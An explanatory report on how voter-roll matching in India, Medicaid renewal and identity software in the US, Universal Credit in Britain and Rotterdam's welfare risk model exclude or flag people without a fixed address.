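The matching software is called ERONET, short for Electoral Roll Officers' Network. The Commission has not published ERONET's matching rules, and Gupta (2026) writes in *India’s SIR Voter Purge Shows Digital Authoritarianism in Action* that nobody outside the Commission can inspect the system. ERONET might add up weights, as in the invented example, or it might apply fixed rules or do something else. So the formula shows why moving makes matching harder in general, but not why ERONET flagged a particular voter.

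Gupta points out that voters had to do much less in the revision of 2002 to 2004. Enumerators filled in the record, voters had no form to return by a deadline, and the guidelines said that judging citizenship was not the enumerator's job. The new procedure moves much of that work to the voter. An eligible voter can now drop off the roll because no officer came, because nobody could link her to the old roll, or because the software linked her and then flagged the link.

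### What 130 million missing names means

By October 2026, India's draft voter rolls had left out more than 130 million names, 61.5 million of them in the latest phase. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) calls the removals arbitrary and deeply flawed. The total includes the dead, duplicate entries, people who had registered elsewhere, and people later restored to the final roll, so it is not a count of people who wrongly lost their vote.

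Bihar's figures give a better idea of what such a total includes. Its draft roll had about 6.5 million fewer names than the old one. The Commission said at the time that roughly 2.2 million of these people had died, 700,000 had registered more than once, and 3.6 million had moved away for good or could not be found. After hearing claims and objections, it removed another 366,000 names and added 2.15 million, leaving 74.2 million. These totals add up, although SabrangIndia's *SC greenlights SIR, upholds ECI’s power to revise electoral rolls* makes an arithmetic mistake and says about 2.2 million voters are unexplained. The additions include first-time voters, so they don't show how many of the 6.5 million got back on the roll.

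The 3.6 million matter most here because officers put both people who had moved and people they could not find into this group. Indian voters register where they ordinarily live, so an officer who removes a family that has left may be following the law. The family then has to register in the new place. If it moves every few months, it could end up on no roll and unable to vote, even if each deletion was correct.

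Some voters are wrongly labelled as having moved. Karnataka's list of absent, shifted, dead, duplicate and other voters had 11.1 million names on it, a fifth of the state's electorate, and covered almost half the voters in Bengaluru. In *Wrongly flagged as ‘shifted’*, Sheth and Priya spoke to a journalist whom officers had marked as shifted, even though his family had lived in the same area for years and he had taken a day off work to hand in his form. His booth officer promised to correct the error, but he had found out in time and knew whom to call. Officials published the list only three days before the deadline for returning forms.

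Outside the revision, an officer who wants to delete a "shifted" voter normally has to send a notice and, if the voter replies, hold a hearing. In *Reality Check*, The Reporters' Collective doubts that officers could have done this for tens of millions of people in 90 days. The Commission responds that the revision has its own safeguards. For example, according to an Election Commission of India (2026) list for one area of Meghalaya, booth officers consult political parties' agents when they list people whose forms they have not received. These agents have a reason to speak up for their own party's voters, but they may not know people who arrived last month.

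### When the government demolishes the address

In Delhi the draft roll left out 4.76 million of about 14.5 million voters, or 33%. The Reporters' Collective's *Delhi SIR* analysed the lists booth by booth, despite obstacles on the Commission's website. The Commission's guidelines tell the registration officer to check personally any booth that loses more than 2% of its voters. Only 51 of Delhi's 14,947 booths stayed within that limit, so the officers for its 70 constituencies would each have had about 213 booths to check on average.

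At 29 booths, the list had lost more than 70% of its voters. Nine of those booths were in places where the government had demolished homes, and there the list had lost 8,800 of 10,015 voters (88%). That rate is not typical of demolished areas, since the reporters started from the booths with the most deletions, and some of these people had moved. But the government had given several of them new addresses, and another part of the state still treated them as untraceable.

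At a booth in Bela Estate, an informal settlement in Delhi, officials removed 728 of 729 voters from the electoral roll. Biswas (2026), in *A Delhi SIR mystery*, reports that a polling officer called their homes "unauthorised", which is not a ground for deletion in electoral law. If the officer's account is right, these voters were removed because an official objected to the kind of address they had, and better record matching would not have kept them on the roll.

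Excluded voters who get back onto the roll can still lose their continuous voting history. In Delhi, they have had to use Form 6 and declare themselves first-time applicants. Residents of demolished settlements use their voting history to prove how long they lived there and that they qualify for state benefits. Two petitioners have asked the Supreme Court to order a separate way of restoring old entries.

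### Kolkata's pavement dwellers

Sabita Mandal is 68, partly blind, and has lived on a pavement in south Kolkata for seven years. She has a voter card, but she told Down To Earth's reporter for *Homeless & voiceless* that no officer came to check her papers before the West Bengal state election in April 2026. On election day she watched other people queue at a nearby polling booth.

Most of the pavement dwellers in the article had the same experience. The exceptions were a few people whom officers had linked to their old neighbourhoods, and a graduate who got onto the list because she knew some political workers. These are interviews, not a survey, so they can't show how many eligible voters the officers missed. The 2011 census counted about 134,000 homeless people in West Bengal, more than half of them in Kolkata, but that count includes children and is 15 years old.

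A senior lawyer told Down To Earth that the law doesn't require homeless applicants to provide documentary proof of residence. Instead, the lawyer said, the booth officer should visit the pavement or flyover at night, several times if necessary, to confirm that the person sleeps there. Officials in the state had previously enrolled people using their nearest lamp post as an address. This time, election officials speaking anonymously said they had received no instruction to include pavement dwellers.

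Nor were these people especially hard to find. Candidates from several parties came to the pavement to ask for their votes.

ERONET could not have made an error about someone who never received a form, so even perfect matching software would not have helped them. The official totals also undercount these people, because they leave out pavement dwellers who had never registered. Those already on the roll may have been among the 9.1 million people deleted in West Bengal.

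### No link to the old roll

Other people got a form but could not link themselves to an entry from 2002 or 2003. Nobody under about 40 was old enough to be on the 2003 roll in Bihar, so younger voters had to rely on a parent's entry or produce documents. A parent's entry is easy to find for someone whose parents voted in the village where he still lives. It is much harder to find if his parents followed building work or moved with their animals, because he may not know where they registered, and officials may never have enrolled them.

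People whose records the software cannot match must show papers to election officers, and those without secure homes often lose theirs. Pavement dwellers in Kolkata said that floods had destroyed some of their documents and that evictions by police and city staff had damaged others. Some said they could not have produced the papers even if an officer had asked.

In Bihar, the Supreme Court reduced this problem by making the Commission accept more documents, including Aadhaar, the national identity number. But the court allowed Aadhaar only as proof of identity, since it does not prove citizenship, and let officers ask for more proof if they doubted a claim.

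There is no good evidence on how many voters failed at this stage because they or their parents had moved. This is partly because figures for notices often do not separate voters who could not be linked from those whose links looked wrong.

### Linked and then flagged

In West Bengal, officers linked about 2.7 million voters to the old rolls but later removed them for a "logical discrepancy". These voters made up nearly a third of all names deleted in the state. The election has already taken place without them, and Down To Earth expects their cases to take years.

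Fathima and Singaravel, in *Explained*, describe "logical discrepancy" as an administrative category for records that look inconsistent with an older electoral roll or with a voter's family relationships. The term does not appear in election law. Officials in different states have given different lists of triggers, and Karnataka alone could use up to 11.

Many of the known examples are harmless differences. Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* describes a voter who had to defend his place on the roll because his surname, Banerjee, is an anglicised form of Bandopadhyay. A retired High Court judge submitted his documents twice and was still marked "not found", although officials later restored him. Kava and Sheth's *Twins flagged as ‘logical discrepancy’ in Karnataka’s SIR, as lakhs get notices* reports that the checks in Karnataka flagged twins, presumably because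 a rule requires siblings to be born months apart.

In the latest phase, about 17.6 million voters in Telangana, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Delhi were sent notices. Outlook India's *SIR And ERONET* (2026) attributes many of the mismatches to spelling, transliteration between scripts and errors in the old data. A notice does not itself remove a voter from the roll, and an unknown share of these voters will stay on it. AI could probably prevent many of the notices, since a language model trained on enough Bengali names would match Banerjee with Bandopadhyay, which is the same surname.

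No published evidence shows that frequent movers are more likely to be flagged. The known triggers concern names, ages and relatives, and records of these can also be wrong for a family that never moves. Geo News' *Indians struggle to prove voting eligibility amid voter roll revision* says Muslims make up a disproportionate share of the voters flagged in parts of India, so religion may affect who is flagged more than mobility does. But people who move are less likely to receive the notice or attend a hearing near an address they have left.

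The notices can also be hard to answer. Kava and Sheth met people who could not tell why they had received one or what would count as proof. Indiana's courts struck down benefit refusals for much the same reason.

Local officers seem to have lost some control over the outcome. The New Indian Express' *Maharashtra CEO writes to EC seeking more powers for EROs* (2026) reports that the state's chief election official asked the Election Commission to change its software so that registration officers, who are legally responsible for the roll, could deal with discrepancies themselves. Bovens and Zouridis found something similar in Dutch student grants, where discretion had moved from officials to system designers.

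Correct matching can also cause trouble. In the United States, activists use a tool called ELLY to look for voters they might challenge. It flags people who appear on the postal service's change-of-address list or are registered at a non-residential address (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). A homeless voter who registers at a shelter could be flagged even though every field in the record is right.

### What the Supreme Court decided

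On 27 May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the revision in Bihar. The petitioners had relied on a 1995 ruling, which arose after officials treated the 18,000 residents of a Delhi slum colony as suspected foreigners and more than 16,000 of them lost their votes. The court presumed then that anyone already on the roll had been properly enrolled. The judges now held that this presumption weakens when nobody has checked the roll door to door for more than 20 years.

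The judges also found the exercise proportionate. They reasoned that accurate rolls were a legitimate aim, that visiting homes was a sensible way to achieve it, and that the Commission was better placed than judges to decide how large the check should be. They thought the balance was fair partly because of safeguards the court had ordered in 2025. The Commission had to publish the missing names with reasons, and legal volunteers had to help people file claims.

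Verfassungsblog's *Power Without Oversight* (2026) argues mainly that the Commission has great power and too little oversight, and that the ruling did not change this. It also criticises the ruling for coming six months after Bihar had voted, too late to help anyone wrongly excluded from that election. The court could have paused the revision until after the election but chose not to. The safeguards also favour people with an address. Someone living on a pavement can use a published list only if she hears about it and finds her name among millions.

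The court let the Commission look into citizenship, but only to decide who may vote. If the Commission doubts that someone is a citizen, it has to refer the case to the central government for a decision. The judges gave it four weeks to send the names of people it had removed from the roll in Bihar on these grounds. This prevents a booth officer from taking away someone's citizenship, but a voter who can't produce old papers may now also face a citizenship inquiry. Being left off the roll can also affect welfare, since West Bengal's new government has reportedly said it will withhold some benefits from people who are not on it.

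The ruling did not settle whether the Commission may use logical discrepancies. At a hearing in September the judges said notices were going out "almost mechanically", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Notices going almost mechanically’* (2026). The next day *The Indian Express* reported that two of the Commission's three members had objected at least 14 times in ten months to how it was running the revision and its database. Days later the Commission announced that booth officers would collect documents from the homes of people who had received notices. This should help voters who are old, ill or unable to miss a day's work, but it does little for people without a home.

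In October the Commission's lawyer argued that the court had already examined every step of the revision. The judges disagreed. Roy's *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR* reports that they said they had allowed the "logical discrepancy" category in West Bengal only as an interim measure. According to *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement* (Jain, 2026), they also asked how someone already on the 2003 roll could be a logical discrepancy. The judges urged the Commission to seek out voters missing from the draft rolls.

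The legal question may be settled too late for Delhi. *Delhi SIR* (Mohanty, 2026) gives 25 November as the last day for claims there and 22 December as the date of the final roll. Matching is also becoming part of routine roll maintenance. *ECI directs BLOs to verify voter details* (webindia123, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission told election officials in 26 states and union territories to compare roll entries with data from the revision and correct probable errors.

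The India Forum recommends that the Commission audit the final rolls, re-enrol people it wrongly deleted and make house-to-house enumeration compulsory. An audit would catch many incorrect matches, but it would not find people who had never been on a roll. House-to-house visits would miss them too unless officers also went to pavements and camps.

### Nomadic and denotified tribes

There is very little evidence on nomadic and denotified tribes. The one direct example comes from a report described by The Wire. In Umaria, a village in the Jabalpur district of Madhya Pradesh, about 150 voters from a nomadic tribe feared being deleted from the voter rolls. They complained of being labelled "Rohingya" or "Bangladeshi", although they had documents showing that their fathers and forefathers had been on the rolls.

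If the voters' account is accurate, matching was not the main problem, since they had the family link the procedure requires. Someone suspected them of being foreign anyway. One village is not enough to show how common this is, and the report gives the voters' side.

Nomadic communities are likely to do badly because they are more likely to be away when an officer calls, and their parents are less likely to be on an old roll. But settled members of denotified tribes, who are probably the majority, might have no more trouble than their neighbours, and nobody has measured the difference.

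The published lists make it hard to find out whether the revision of voter rolls removes nomadic people more often than others. The Meghalaya list gives each missing voter's name, relative, age, gender and the reason for exclusion, but not caste or tribe. In six states, The Reporters' Collective found that lists of suspect voters in the latest phase no longer gave gender, so researchers could not repeat earlier work showing that the revision hit women harder. They could still compare deletions at booths near known nomadic settlements with those at neighbouring booths, much as reporters in Delhi did for demolished homes.

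## Do benefit failures come from the software or from the address rules?

In Kolkata, pavement dwellers' problems began when no officer brought them a form. The cause is often harder to identify when someone without an address loses a benefit. Critics of automation blame the automated system, as many did in Indiana. Others reply that the law requires agencies to check where claimants live and to stop paying people who don't answer letters, so a clerk using paper files would have had to do the same.

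Suppose a woman loses her health cover because she missed a letter. Better software might have renewed it from wage records without sending a letter, and a different rule might have kept her covered until an official had spoken to her. Either change would have saved her cover, so asking whether the rule or the software caused most of the loss makes little sense. It is more useful to ask which change would help more people, and whether it would help those who get no post.

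A claim can go wrong at five stages. The table uses Medicaid, one of the benefits that Indiana tried to automate.

| Stage | What the rule asks for | What a designer or local office may add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Evidence that she is who she claims to be | A phone account in her own name |
| Proof of residence | Living in the state | A utility bill, or a compulsory street field |
| Data match | A renewal from existing data, if possible | One check for a whole household |
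| Notice | A request for information before her cover ends | One letter to the last known address |
| Renewal | A reply by a deadline | A form she can return only online |

Federal law does not require a fixed address for Medicaid or food stamps, and states must have a way to get Medicaid cards to people with no home or mailing address. If an office insists on a utility bill, that requirement therefore comes from its own software or manual. But the rules still depend on the state being able to reach people, and they let it end coverage for anyone who doesn't reply.

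### Proving who you are online

Suppose the woman sleeps in her car and wants to open an account with Login.gov, the sign-in service used by at least 21 large federal agencies. *Identity Verification* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, explains the process. She enters her name, date of birth, home address and Social Security number, and photographs both sides of a valid state identity card. LexisNexis, a data company, checks that the card looks genuine and that the details all belong to the same person. Another service compares her details with the state's records. LexisNexis then checks that she pays the bill for her phone number.

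She might pass with an old address, because these checks compare her details with her card and other records and don't verify where she is staying. But she could easily fail the phone check if she is on her sister's plan. That check is partly a design choice. The usual process under federal guidelines includes sending a code to a phone number the service has validated, but checking who pays the bill is only one way to validate the number.

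Login.gov also lets people finish the process at a post office, where a clerk compares the card with the person holding it. This helps someone who can't take a clear photograph of her card. But she must bring a barcode, which the system issues only after running its electronic checks, so going in person may not get her past a failed check.

She also has to keep the phone working. Digital Government Hub quotes Chris, an Arizona claimant who couldn't get the texts needed to recover accounts when money for phone service ran out.

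Many people with a fixed address also fail to create online accounts. The Small Business Administration told the Government Accountability Office that 30 to 40% of its users failed while creating a Login.gov account. There is no good public figure for the failure rate among people without a fixed address.

The General Services Administration, which runs Login.gov, promised in an official notice (GSA, 2023) to run a study that might have helped. The agency planned to test face comparison and checks based on phone accounts and credit history. A credit-history check looks for a person's details in records of past borrowing, so it is likely to work badly for someone who has never had a loan or whose records show several old addresses.

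The results published so far cover only products that compare a selfie with an identity card. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 people tried five such products on their own phones. The best rejected 10.5% of genuine users, three others rejected 14 to 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin unusually often.

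Everyone in these results had an identity card and a phone with a camera, and the analysis left out people who gave up partway, so failure rates are probably higher among the general public. The study did not report results by housing, so it can't show whether people who sleep in cars fail more often than people who live in flats.

### Twenty-seven million disenrolments

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money for Medicaid on condition that they kept almost everyone enrolled. That condition ended on 31 March 2023, and states then had to check whether each person still qualified. GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* counts 89 million completed checks by September 2024. States ended cover in 26.8 million of them, or 30%. About 70% of those, or nearly 19 million, were procedural terminations, meaning the person had not returned a form or document and the state had not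 found them ineligible. Total enrolment fell by only 14.7 million, partly because new people joined and others came back.

Many of the people who lost cover in these 19 million terminations may no longer have qualified. Some had probably found jobs with insurance and ignored the form. *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal* points out that nobody decided whether the people terminated were eligible, so the number who lost cover wrongly is unknown.

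Losing cover at renewal was also common before the pandemic. Dague and Myerson (2024), in *Loss of Medicaid Coverage During the Renewal Process*, studied Wisconsin, which posted renewal notices to people in their eleventh month of cover. One in five of those still enrolled lost cover at the deadline. Of these, 37% were back within six months, which suggests many had qualified all along. Another 53% stayed off Medicaid for at least a year, but they could include both people with better jobs and people who had given up.

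Nobody knows how many of the 19 million terminations began with a returned letter. States reported procedural terminations as a single total, combining people who never got the form with people who got it and didn't reply. Congress anticipated part of this problem. To keep some of the extra federal money during 2023, states had to try more than one way of reaching people before ending their coverage because of returned mail. This helps if the state has a working phone number. But if the new tenant at an old address throws the letter away, it never comes back and the state has no reason to try again.

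KFF Health News' *Unsheltered People Are Losing Medicaid in Redetermination Mix-Ups* found no public data on how many homeless people lost Medicaid, in Montana or nationally. It describes Tashya Evans, who moved from one Montana city to another and never received the Medicaid paperwork. She went to the public assistance office, but staff had no time to explain the forms. She couldn't get through on the help line, and she couldn't spend the day on hold because she had a job. She went without blood pressure medicine because she could no longer afford it.

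A case manager at a shelter in Bozeman, Montana, told the same reporters that letters arrived two weeks after the deadlines in them. One of her clients had to do an interview to keep his coverage. He waited for several calls from the state that never came, and eventually he gave up. A reliable address would have helped Evans, but this man needed an official to call him.

The California Health Care Foundation (2024) warned that homeless people miss renewal packets because their contact details go out of date. It recommended a report whose proposals included a dedicated call centre for them. With a call centre, they wouldn't have to rely on the post, but they would still need a phone and some idea that their cover was about to end.

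### When the automatic check goes wrong

Before sending someone a renewal form, a state must try to renew that person's Medicaid coverage using data it already has, such as wage records or a food-stamp file. GAO's *Medicaid*, a July 2024 report, found that 29 states had sometimes checked whole households, although the rule required them to check each person separately.

Children can qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than adults. If a mother earned too much for her own cover, the software might send a form instead of renewing anyone in the household, even though the state's data showed that her son still qualified. He could keep his cover if she returned the form, but he could lose it if the family had moved and she never saw the form. The fault would therefore have done the most harm to families who had trouble getting post.

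*Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (September 2023), an announcement from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, put the number of people affected at nearly 500,000. GAO later put the number at about 420,000, and CMS told GAO that all of them had regained coverage by January 2024.

The Illinois failure came partly from how state officials read the rules. They had not understood the federal guidance to require a separate check for each person, and the state's system followed their interpretation. Texas is a clearer case of software failure. Its system ended some people's cover without processing the forms they had sent back, and system errors there removed about 100,000 eligible people. Software also made the opposite error in California, where a defect kept about 175,000 people enrolled after they should have lost cover.

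The household errors and the Texas errors together removed about 520,000 people, or 2% of the 26.8 million. That is a low estimate of the software's share, because it covers only errors that officials found and corrected, and leaves out people who got a form because their state never tried to renew them automatically. GAO reports that 26 states did not try automatic renewal for certain groups, such as disabled people, in some cases because their records were on older systems that could not connect to the others.

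### Same law, different software

States that followed the same federal rule got very different results. In July 2023, Pennsylvania automatically renewed Medicaid coverage for under 5% of people, while Oregon did so for 86%, according to Farrell's *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*. Farrell led work on this problem at the US Digital Service, a federal technology team.

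Six team members visited states and reviewed the rules as programmers had coded them. One mistake they describe was multiplying quarterly income by 12 instead of four to get yearly income. A worker who earned $4,000 a quarter, or $16,000 a year, would then appear to earn $48,000 and look far too well off for Medicaid.

Farrell, Pamela Herd, Donald Moynihan and two colleagues later compared four of these states with states that had not had the team's help. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's summary, *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025), automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and total renewals by 7.7 points, while procedural denials fell by more than eight points. So of every 22 extra automatic renewals, about 14 went to people who would have renewed anyway but were spared the form, and the other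 eight went to people who would otherwise have lost their cover.

This study is the best evidence that poor implementation, and not only the law, was causing people to lose their cover. The team also redesigned letters and pushed contractors to work faster, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of software. Some states had been lagging and might have caught up anyway, although comparing them with other states should remove part of that effect. One of the study's authors had also worked on the project it evaluated.

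Extra contact seems to achieve less. *Navigating Medicaid* (Myerson, Espeseth and Dague, 2025) describes an experiment in which everyone got written messages about where to find help with renewal, and some also got a phone call. The call raised renewals by one percentage point. A call can't help someone whose number has changed. The two studies covered different people, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

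Changing the rule can work too. Maine stopped nearly all procedural terminations between August 2023 and August 2024, and ended cover in only 8% of the cases it checked, the lowest share in the country. A pause like this protects people even if the state has no data about them and no way to reach them, but it also keeps people enrolled who no longer qualify. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) describes a similar trade-off with the protection during the pandemic, which kept cover stable but raised spending.

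### People who get no letters

Automatic renewal should most help people who never get letters, as long as the state has enough data about them. In this invented example, everybody still qualifies, and anyone the state can't renew automatically has to return a form.

| Group | Renewed automatically | Return the form, if they need one | Lose cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable post, little automation | 10% | 80% | 18% |
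| Unreliable post, little automation | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| Reliable post, good automation | 70% | 80% | 6% |
| Unreliable post, good automation | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| Unreliable post, good automation but poor records | 40% | 30% | 42% |

With little automation, people with unreliable post are 45 percentage points more likely to lose cover than people with reliable post. Good automation reduces this gap to 15 points if the state's records cover both groups equally well, but only to 36 points if its records on people with unreliable post are worse. In the second case, people with unreliable post are much less likely to lose cover than they were with little automation, but they are seven times as likely to lose it as people with reliable post, up from three and a half times.

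A wage database may have nothing recent on people with no income, and software that treats this as missing information will send them a form. GAO found that during the renewals, 38 states got federal permission to use older evidence of low or no income when newer data were missing. States needed this change in the rule before they could program their software to handle these cases differently.

No published comparison shows how well any of this worked for homeless people. GAO studied five states closely, and all five broke down their results by age and place. Some also broke them down by race, language or tribe, but none did so by housing status.

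### What the 2025 budget law changes

In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law, H.R.1, that will make many adults on Medicaid show that they work, study or volunteer, usually for 80 hours a month. The law exempts several groups, including some carers, pregnant women and people who are "medically frail", but not homeless people (Everhart, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026, *Minimizing H.R.1-related Medicaid coverage disruptions for high-risk patients*). Under a federal rule issued in June 2026, homelessness is not a medical condition and does not make anyone medically frail. The rule also directs states to consider how severe a person's illness is and how much it limits them.

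Many homeless people should qualify for an exemption on other grounds. Everhart and colleagues looked at 2021 records for patients of a large public health system in Denver. Of the 2,074 homeless people in the group that the law affects, 76% appeared to qualify for at least one exemption, compared with 52% of the whole group. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers counted a wide range of mental health and addiction diagnoses without checking their severity, or higher, because they did not look for every exemption.

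Whether these people keep their cover will depend partly on software. The law requires states to use automated systems to check who is working or exempt. But Everhart and colleagues identified exemptions by linking hospital, Medicaid, homelessness and prison records, and a state that checked only wages would miss most of them. The people it missed would then have to prove their illness themselves.

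The other 24%, about 500 people in Denver, showed no sign of the exemptions the researchers looked for. Good software could still help those with a payslip. It could do little for people who work for cash or cannot find work, and they would lose coverage because of the rule itself.

TechTarget's *Study* reports that the law also requires states to start checking this group every six months, instead of every year, by January 2027. If each check removed 20% of people, as the yearly one did in Wisconsin, two checks a year would remove 36%. The real increase should be smaller, because people who get through the first check are probably better at getting through the second.

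States will also have to check regularly for enrollees' new addresses in sources such as returned mail, health insurers' records and the postal service's change-of-address list, partly to find people enrolled in two states. The searches should help a family that moves to another flat and forgets to tell the Medicaid office, but someone who leaves a flat to live in a car has no new address to find.

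Adults without children at home can usually get only three months of food stamps in three years unless they work enough hours. Homeless people were exempt from this limit from 2023 until a 2025 law ended the exemption. An accurate record that someone was homeless could previously protect that person's food stamps, but it no longer does, even if the software processes it correctly.

There is little public evidence on how states are automating the new checks. StateScoop, a news site about technology in state government, reports that Arizona is working on screening tools and better use of its existing data. Arizona is well prepared, since it reported renewing 82% of people automatically in 2024. Less prepared states will get less help than they did in 2023, because the federal government has replaced the US Digital Service with a body that has other priorities.

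Farrell writes that Georgia has spent twice as much on administration and consultants as on health care under its own, earlier work requirement. Everhart and colleagues cite a Congressional Budget Office projection that more than 5.2 million people will lose Medicaid over ten years because they can't meet the new requirement or can't prove that they are exempt. The projection does not separate these two groups, and better software could help only people who are exempt but can't prove it.

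### Universal Credit and Travellers

Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, doesn't require a fixed address. Claimants can give a friend's address or, in some cases, the jobcentre's. Most manage their claims through an online account, which should suit travelling people who use the internet, because they can read messages wherever they have a phone signal. But 2018 research by Friends, Families and Travellers found that one in five Gypsies and Travellers who took part had never used the internet, compared with one in ten people in the general population. The proportion has probably fallen since then.

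Even people with a house can have trouble with the online system. Michael, the Irish Traveller whose payments the department had wrongly reduced, had asked to manage his claim by phone. The charity says the department ignored his requests, although it knew he had difficulty reading. Universal Credit allows claims by phone, so neither the benefit rules nor the software had to prevent him from using one.

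Travellers on sites often pay one rent for the pitch and another for the mobile home on it. Universal Credit's help with housing costs is often too small to cover both, which is a policy problem. But the charity has also heard of jobcentre staff who did not know how to apply that help to two rents, which is more a problem of training and form design. Families can ask for a discretionary payment to cover the difference, but the charity says it lasts six months at most.

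Britain has no figures like the American ones on procedural terminations to show how many Travellers lose money because of missed letters. The charity reports that people can lose their benefits when post goes missing, but it doesn't compare these losses with those caused by online forms or by staff.

A national digital identity could let people prove who they are without giving an address. The British government announced one in September 2025 and in January 2026 dropped its plan to make people use it to prove their right to work. As first described, it would contain the holder's name, date of birth, photograph and nationality or residency status. A Traveller would still need enough documents to get one and some way to hear from the benefits office.

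## Do risk scores count frequent moves or missing data against people?

A woman with no fixed address who is granted a benefit can still be investigated because she has moved often. Most agencies can check only a small share of their claims in depth, so some choose which ones to check using risk scores from a model trained on past investigations. Frequent moves can raise a person's score even if nobody intended this and no field in the data records homelessness.

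### A worked example

Suppose an office starts every claimant at −3. It adds 1.2 for anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year, and 0.8 for anyone with three or more recorded moves in the past five years. The total, x, is the log-odds that the claim contains an error, and this formula turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The office investigates everyone who scores 20% or more.

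| Claimant | x | Score | Investigated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 4.7% | No |
| Three or more moves | −2.2 | 10.0% | No |
| Under a year at the address | −1.8 | 14.2% | No |
| Both | −1.0 | 26.9% | Yes |

The difference between the top and bottom rows comes entirely from the claimants' moves. The claimants may have the same income and family circumstances and be equally honest.

The score may accurately reflect past investigations, which found errors in about 27% of claims like the one in the bottom row. Claimants usually have to report a change of address, so a family that moves six times has six chances to report one late. The number of moves would then indicate late paperwork as much as fraud, and a model trained on all errors together cannot separate the two. Even if the score is accurate, about 73 of every 100 people in the bottom row have made no error.

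Missing data causes a different problem, because the score then depends on a made-up number. A woman who sleeps in her van has no move-in date, but the formula needs a number of days. If the programmers store the blank as zero, the office treats her as someone who moved in today and gives her a score of 14.2%, even if she has parked in the same street for five years. If they fill blanks with the average stay of, say, eight years, she gets 4.7%.

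Suppose also that the office counts only registered moves. Someone who sleeps in a new place every week and registers none of them stays at 14.2%. Someone who keeps her records up to date by registering three short stays gets 26.9% and is investigated.

Programmers can avoid invented values by giving "no address" its own field and letting the model learn a weight for it, but this requires enough examples. If the training data includes only 20 people with no address and three of them had errors, their error rate is 15%. A fourth person with an error would raise it to 20%, so a single case could decide whether the office investigates everyone without an address.

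Officials can write the same suspicion into a rule by hand. A profile published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, picks out addresses where people registered as residents on three or more dates in 12 months, because some of those moves may exist only on paper. Wrong addresses are a real problem, and *Denken over ‘maximaal haalbare kwaliteit’ van het adresgegeven in de BRP* (Korpel, Kok and Hogendoorn, 2022) cites an estimate that the population register had the wrong address for 2.0 to 3.3% of people in late 2021. The profile ignores postal addresses, so it should not flag a charity that receives homeless people's letters. But it could easily flag a flat whose tenant had put up several friends in turn.

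### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learned score to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, which combined 500 decision trees and 315 variables, and published its findings with WIRED in 2023. On average, the city selected the 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had their homes searched by investigators, who reportedly counted toothbrushes. As in the invented office, the training data gave deliberate and accidental rule-breaking the same label.

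*The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis by Versluis (2025), lists the variables, 24 of which concerned addresses. They include the number of registered addresses, the number of postal addresses and the days since the person moved in. Another divides the number of districts a person has lived in by the number of home addresses. For someone who has never had a home address, this means dividing by zero, so the programmers had to choose a default or leave a blank.

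It is hard to tell how much recent moves affected the scores. The website *rotterdam risk scores*, which lets visitors run the model, shows one of its 500 decision trees. That tree splits people by whether they have lived at their address for less than 4,550 days, or about twelve and a half years, so someone who moved last week follows the same branch as someone who moved ten years ago. The other trees may have used different cut-offs.

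Lighthouse tested each variable by copying the training data, changing one value for everybody and comparing the scores. To test the number of days a person had been at their address, it made copies with 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days, but it did not discuss the result in its methodology. It reported that living situation affected scores. A man who shared a home with three others in Delfshaven, a district where most residents have a migrant background, scored higher than one who lived alone in a less mixed area. In the records, someone sleeping on a friend's sofa might well look like the man in the shared home.

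Nobody tested people without an address as a group. The copy with zero days at the current address comes closest, if Rotterdam stored blank entries as zeros, but anyone who had just moved would also have a zero.

Rotterdam's model also recorded each person's language as a number, and many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. These people were overrepresented among the high scores. The code may not have caused this, since they could have had other things in common, but officials can't explain how the code affects a claimant without knowing what it means.

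The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age influenced the score more than any other variable. In random checks of recipients of all ages, the city found that roughly 21% had broken a rule. If the true rate among young recipients was also 21%, a random sample of 52 could easily have shown anything from 10% to 32%. People without an address are probably a smaller group than people under 27, so the model would have had even fewer examples to learn from.

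The score did find more errors than chance. Gemeente Rotterdam's project team reported in *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report on the 2017 pilot, that it ended benefits or reclaimed money in about 40% of cases with high scores, compared with 30% in a control group. The team investigated 151 people with high scores, so the gain is uncertain, and for about 90 of them the investigation led to neither result. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a later performance chart for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing".

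Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. External auditors had found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results, according to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism charity. The city told Lighthouse that it had changed the variables four times before giving up.

### Fair-looking variables

Some variables that seem fair for settled people may be unfair to people who don't reliably receive letters. In 2023 the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit asked a committee of experts and people affected by such checks which of Rotterdam's variables a city could reasonably use. The committee's advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), rejects postcodes and neighbourhoods but accepts missed appointments and reminders to send in information. A woman who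 collects her post once a month from her sister's house will miss more appointments and need more reminders than her sister. A city that followed this advice could still give her a higher risk score because her post reaches her late.

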